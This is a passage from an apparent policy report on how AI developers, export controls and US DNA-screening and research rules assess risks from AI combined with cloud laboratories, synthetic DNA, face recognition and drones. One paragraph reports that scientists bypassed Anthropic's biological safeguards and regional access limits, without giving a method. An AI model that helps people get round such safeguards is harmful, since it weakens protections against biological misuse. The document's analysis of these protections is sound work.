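| AI and a consumer drone | The same developers, for severe harms only | The manufacturer and the operator, for safe flight | In the EU, the operator of a higher-risk flight, for safety |
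| AI and a cloud laboratory | The same developers, for biological and other severe harms | The provider or customer, when an export needs a licence | OpenAI, under its own framework, for full automation; US research teams with federal funds, for some dangerous work |
| AI and synthetic DNA | The same developers, but not necessarily those of biological design tools | Suppliers that sell to buyers with US federal funds | US research teams with federal funds, for some dangerous work |

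### What AI developers assess

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the safety framework that California law requires of the company and the public summary that it provides under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but only when the harm is severe, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a stalker who identifies one stranger or a smuggler who flies drugs into a prison will never come close to the threshold. A harm that is small each time can therefore become very common without triggering an assessment.

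For biological threats, OpenAI's highest tier includes models combined with other technology. A model reaches this tier if people could connect it to tools and equipment and it could then complete the whole engineering or production cycle without human intervention. The assessment therefore depends on the equipment as well as the model. This is a very high bar. GPT-5 needed Ginkgo's staff to load machines and fix problems, so that project would not have qualified even if its purpose had been harmful.

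A combination that still needs some human help might fall into the tier below, which covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline constant, but it is unclear which laboratory services the novice with the model is supposed to have. If the novice has only the services of 2021, the assessment leaves out any cloud laboratory that has become cheaper or easier to use since then. If the novice has today's services, the assessment attributes some of the laboratories' progress to the model. The second mistake is preferable for a decision about safety, because the assessment then at least measures the total risk people now face.

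Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, defines its biological and chemical thresholds by whom the model helps. The first concerns people with basic technical training. The second concerns a well-resourced team that would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Neither threshold mentions automated laboratories, but Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars, which could afford the $250,000 contract that one cloud laboratory reportedly required. An assessor who takes the second threshold literally should therefore include cloud laboratories in the assessment. The first threshold doesn't specify a budget, so it is harder to tell whether to include them there.

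Anthropic also publishes risk reports that explain how a model's capabilities, possible threats and safeguards relate to each other. For novel weapons, it plans to identify the most worrying routes to harm and share recommendations with policymakers. These routes include steps outside the model, so this work could naturally include a combined assessment.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that the overall risk depends on what several developers do. The argument applies at least as well to laboratories and DNA suppliers, which an AI company has even less control over than other developers.

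Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for testers to give models scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. This is meant to test the kind of system that people are likely to build with the model, but the tests cover only the tools that testers think of.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, also from 2025, goes furthest in covering changes in a model's surroundings. Developers that sign it must consider a model's access to tools and physical systems as a source of risk. They must also update their safety report if they have reason to think their justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or people have integrated it into new products. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

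Under its framework, OpenAI similarly records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might fail. It also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may reveal more. A developer could list a bottleneck among these conditions, such as the lack of a fully automated laboratory for hire, but it would have to notice when that changed. OpenAI's sources include market analyses and outside research, which would help, but a laboratory that relaxes its checks has no matching duty to tell the developers whose assessments relied on those checks.

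Gaps in these frameworks can carry over into law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's and New York's AI safety laws and for the EU's AI Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States still has no federal law giving an agency broad authority over AI.

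### Export controls and cloud laboratories

Governments have traditionally relied on export controls to keep dual-use goods and knowledge away from weapons programmes. In a 2025 study, Brockmann and colleagues identified where these controls would apply as a customer uses a cloud laboratory. They followed the EU's application of the rules of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls related to chemical and biological weapons.

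A customer first opens an account, gives an affiliation and payment details, and plans the experiment in the provider's software. The customer may also send samples, and may need a licence to send a sample across a border if it is on the control list. The customer may also need a licence for an unlisted sample if they know, or the authorities have warned, that it could be for a weapons programme. The instructions for the robots could in principle count as controlled technical data, though the team considers this unlikely.

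The laboratory then runs the experiment, often letting the customer watch the data arrive and change the instructions. At the end, it sends back the results and sometimes a product. Each of these transfers may also need a licence. Data often will not, because most results would be early-stage research and could fall under an exemption for basic science.

The rules fit physical shipments best and services, the laboratory's main product, worst. Customers generally use software that stays on the provider's computers, and governments disagree about whether giving someone access to it is an export. The rules also cover technical assistance, such as training or consulting, but an automated service doesn't match that definition as well as a provider whose staff help design an experiment. The law may therefore apply more readily to a laboratory whose staff help customers than to a fully automated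 one, even though staff are the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

Export controls also depend on something crossing a border, so they have little bearing on dealings between a customer and a laboratory in the same country. A licensing officer looks at the item, its destination and its likely use, so whether an AI model planned the work would matter only if it changed one of those.

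Automated laboratories' software records every action and all the data, which helps investigators. But many countries can punish a breach of export controls only if they prove intent, which is difficult when a machine carried out the work. Before a breach, providers have few warning signs to look for beyond the listed materials, and they may not be able to verify a customer's stated affiliation. Brockmann and colleagues question whether customer identity checks can reasonably work for these laboratories.

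Compliance is also expensive because it requires written procedures, trained staff and regular reviews, which a large drug manufacturer can afford more easily than a start-up. The team therefore puts much of its emphasis on government outreach, which might teach new providers about their obligations before anything goes wrong. It also recommends that the Australia Group discuss how licensing applies to software that customers use remotely, and how laboratory robots and AI-designed experiments affect the risk of weapons development. The second discussion would consider the components together, but it would be among experts and would not oblige anyone to run a test.

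### DNA orders and high-risk research in the United States

DNA synthesis has more specific checks. A biological design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the molecule, and many researchers order their DNA from a company. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace efforts to check these orders back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and its use was voluntary.

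On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life sciences funding who buys synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that make it, will have to use certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders above a minimum length, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

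The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screening systems. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. This improves on the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

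The policy was partly a response to the convergence of AI and biology, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it puts the duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. That division could leave nobody responsible for assessing the combined risk. NIST has warned that current screening systems might fail to detect some dangerous sequences designed with AI, so a design tool and a screening system could be unsafe together even if each passes an ordinary test.

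NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, which would make one agency responsible for testing the combination. It also wants a law covering private buyers, whom current policy omits, and suggests merging two bills already before Congress. Without such a law, a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and firms that screen carefully have to compete with firms that don't.

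A second US policy, dated 20 July, covers the research itself (United States Government, 2026). It ended federal funding for research likely to make a biological agent more dangerous and required independent review of projects that might do so. Purely computational work remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. But the policy applies if a proposal includes plans to create an agent designed on a computer. The research team must then assess the design together with the laboratory work, which is close to a combined assessment.

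The policy also provides for reassessment. If the research or its context changes in a way that increases the risk, a team whose project went through independent review must stop and notify its institution and funder. An AI model that made the next step much easier could count as such a change, but the researchers would have to recognise it as one. Even if nothing changes, the institution must review the project's safety plan at least once a year.

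For AI more generally, the policy creates a group of government agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the outright funding ban on the most dangerous experiments. Monitoring could lead to a combined test, but the policy doesn't require one.

These rules are meant to reduce biological risk, but they also restrict research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the limits could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

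### Rules for faces and drones

Rules on face recognition mostly apply to the database or its use. The EU's AI Act bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and restricts live face recognition by the police in public places. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to assess data processing likely to put people at high risk. A company selling glasses that identify strangers would have to examine the whole process, including the camera, the matching and what happens to the result.

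The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but the exemption is narrow. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that it didn't cover a home security camera that filmed the street. Someone who assembled a system like I-XRAY might therefore have legal duties too, though a person using it for stalking is unlikely to carry out an impact assessment. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on private face recognition. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and lets people sue if they don't. This gives companies a strong reason to be careful but doesn't require them to test anything.

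Drone rules apply to the device, the operator and the flight. In the EU, operators must register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams or carries a camera, unless it is a toy. Ordinary flights must stay within sight and below 120 metres. For many riskier flights, the operator has to assess the whole operation, including the aircraft, the place and the people below. The US also requires owners to register most drones of at least 250 grams, and most of those must broadcast their identity while flying.

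The EU's assessment of riskier drone flights is a good model for combined testing because it starts from the operation instead of the product. It works for a delivery company that wants permission to fly, but it offers much less protection against someone who intends to break the law. It also deals with crashes more than misuse, and it would not normally cover a language model that helped to plan the flight.

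### Who should be responsible

The dispute over responsibility is mainly about combinations that users assemble, because a company that joins the components itself can test them together.

One option is to make AI developers responsible for the assessment. There are few leading developers. The same model can contribute to thousands of combinations, so a safeguard in the model can reduce the risk from all of them. Developers can also watch for misuse, at least of models that people haven't downloaded. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test for and reduce catastrophic risks, publish the findings, and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

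The main drawback of biological safeguards is that they hinder legitimate users, because a vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus looks much like an attacker's. In September, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. It described them as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. This shows a weakness in the safeguards, and perhaps also that they hindered some scientists enough to make bypassing them worth the trouble. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, which should help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers.

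Another answer is to put the checks where people obtain a necessary physical component. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter asking for mandatory checks on DNA orders (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). They argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. If so, the remaining physical barriers become more important. Checking orders also works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

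AI companies have an interest in this answer because other businesses would do most of the work, though that doesn't make it wrong. DNA manufacturers also support it, which is better evidence that the burden is tolerable. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it. Hopkins also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep US customers, which would extend the checks abroad without a treaty.

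Physical checks can still waste a lot of effort. If a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of which is malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff would have to review about 1,000 innocent orders to find the malicious one. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would cut that to about 100. These figures are invented, but they show why accuracy matters so much to ordinary customers when misuse is rare. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) include among their goals for 2030 both cheap and easy access for legitimate customers and screening by more than 80% of suppliers.

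The checks also require funding and staff time. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University is concerned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding, and that Kevin Esvelt of MIT is concerned that the policy will add heavily to biosafety officers' work. Both still welcomed the policy.

This approach suits DNA because the component is necessary, relatively few companies sell it, and most buyers can explain what it is for. Far more people buy consumer drones for ordinary reasons, so questioning each buyer would take a lot of work and reveal little. When glasses are used to identify strangers, the best place for a check is probably the face-search service rather than the glasses.

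Neither approach ensures that anyone notices when a change in one component undermines the assessment of another. A standing body could do that, such as the task force proposed in the UK study or the new US group on AI and biology. It would have no product to defend, could keep a list of bottlenecks that other assessments rely on, and could ask for a combined test when one disappears. But without the power to demand information or order a test, it may only produce reports. Giving it that power would mean companies have another regulator to answer to and must trust it with confidential and sometimes dangerous details. The US group would also miss combinations outside biology.

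The remaining answer is to prepare for harm whatever its cause. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) set prevention alongside detection, attribution and response in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University likewise considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, and told reporters that vaccines and hospital readiness deserve more resources because they help in both natural and deliberate epidemics. Anthropic's proposal to governments also covers resilience.

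Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which combination will cause harm, and it places few restrictions on researchers or hobbyists. But it is expensive, and a government may struggle to keep funding hospital capacity that it hopes not to need. It also works much better for some harms than others. A vaccine can limit an epidemic after it starts, but once a stalker has someone's home address, there may be little the victim can do except move.
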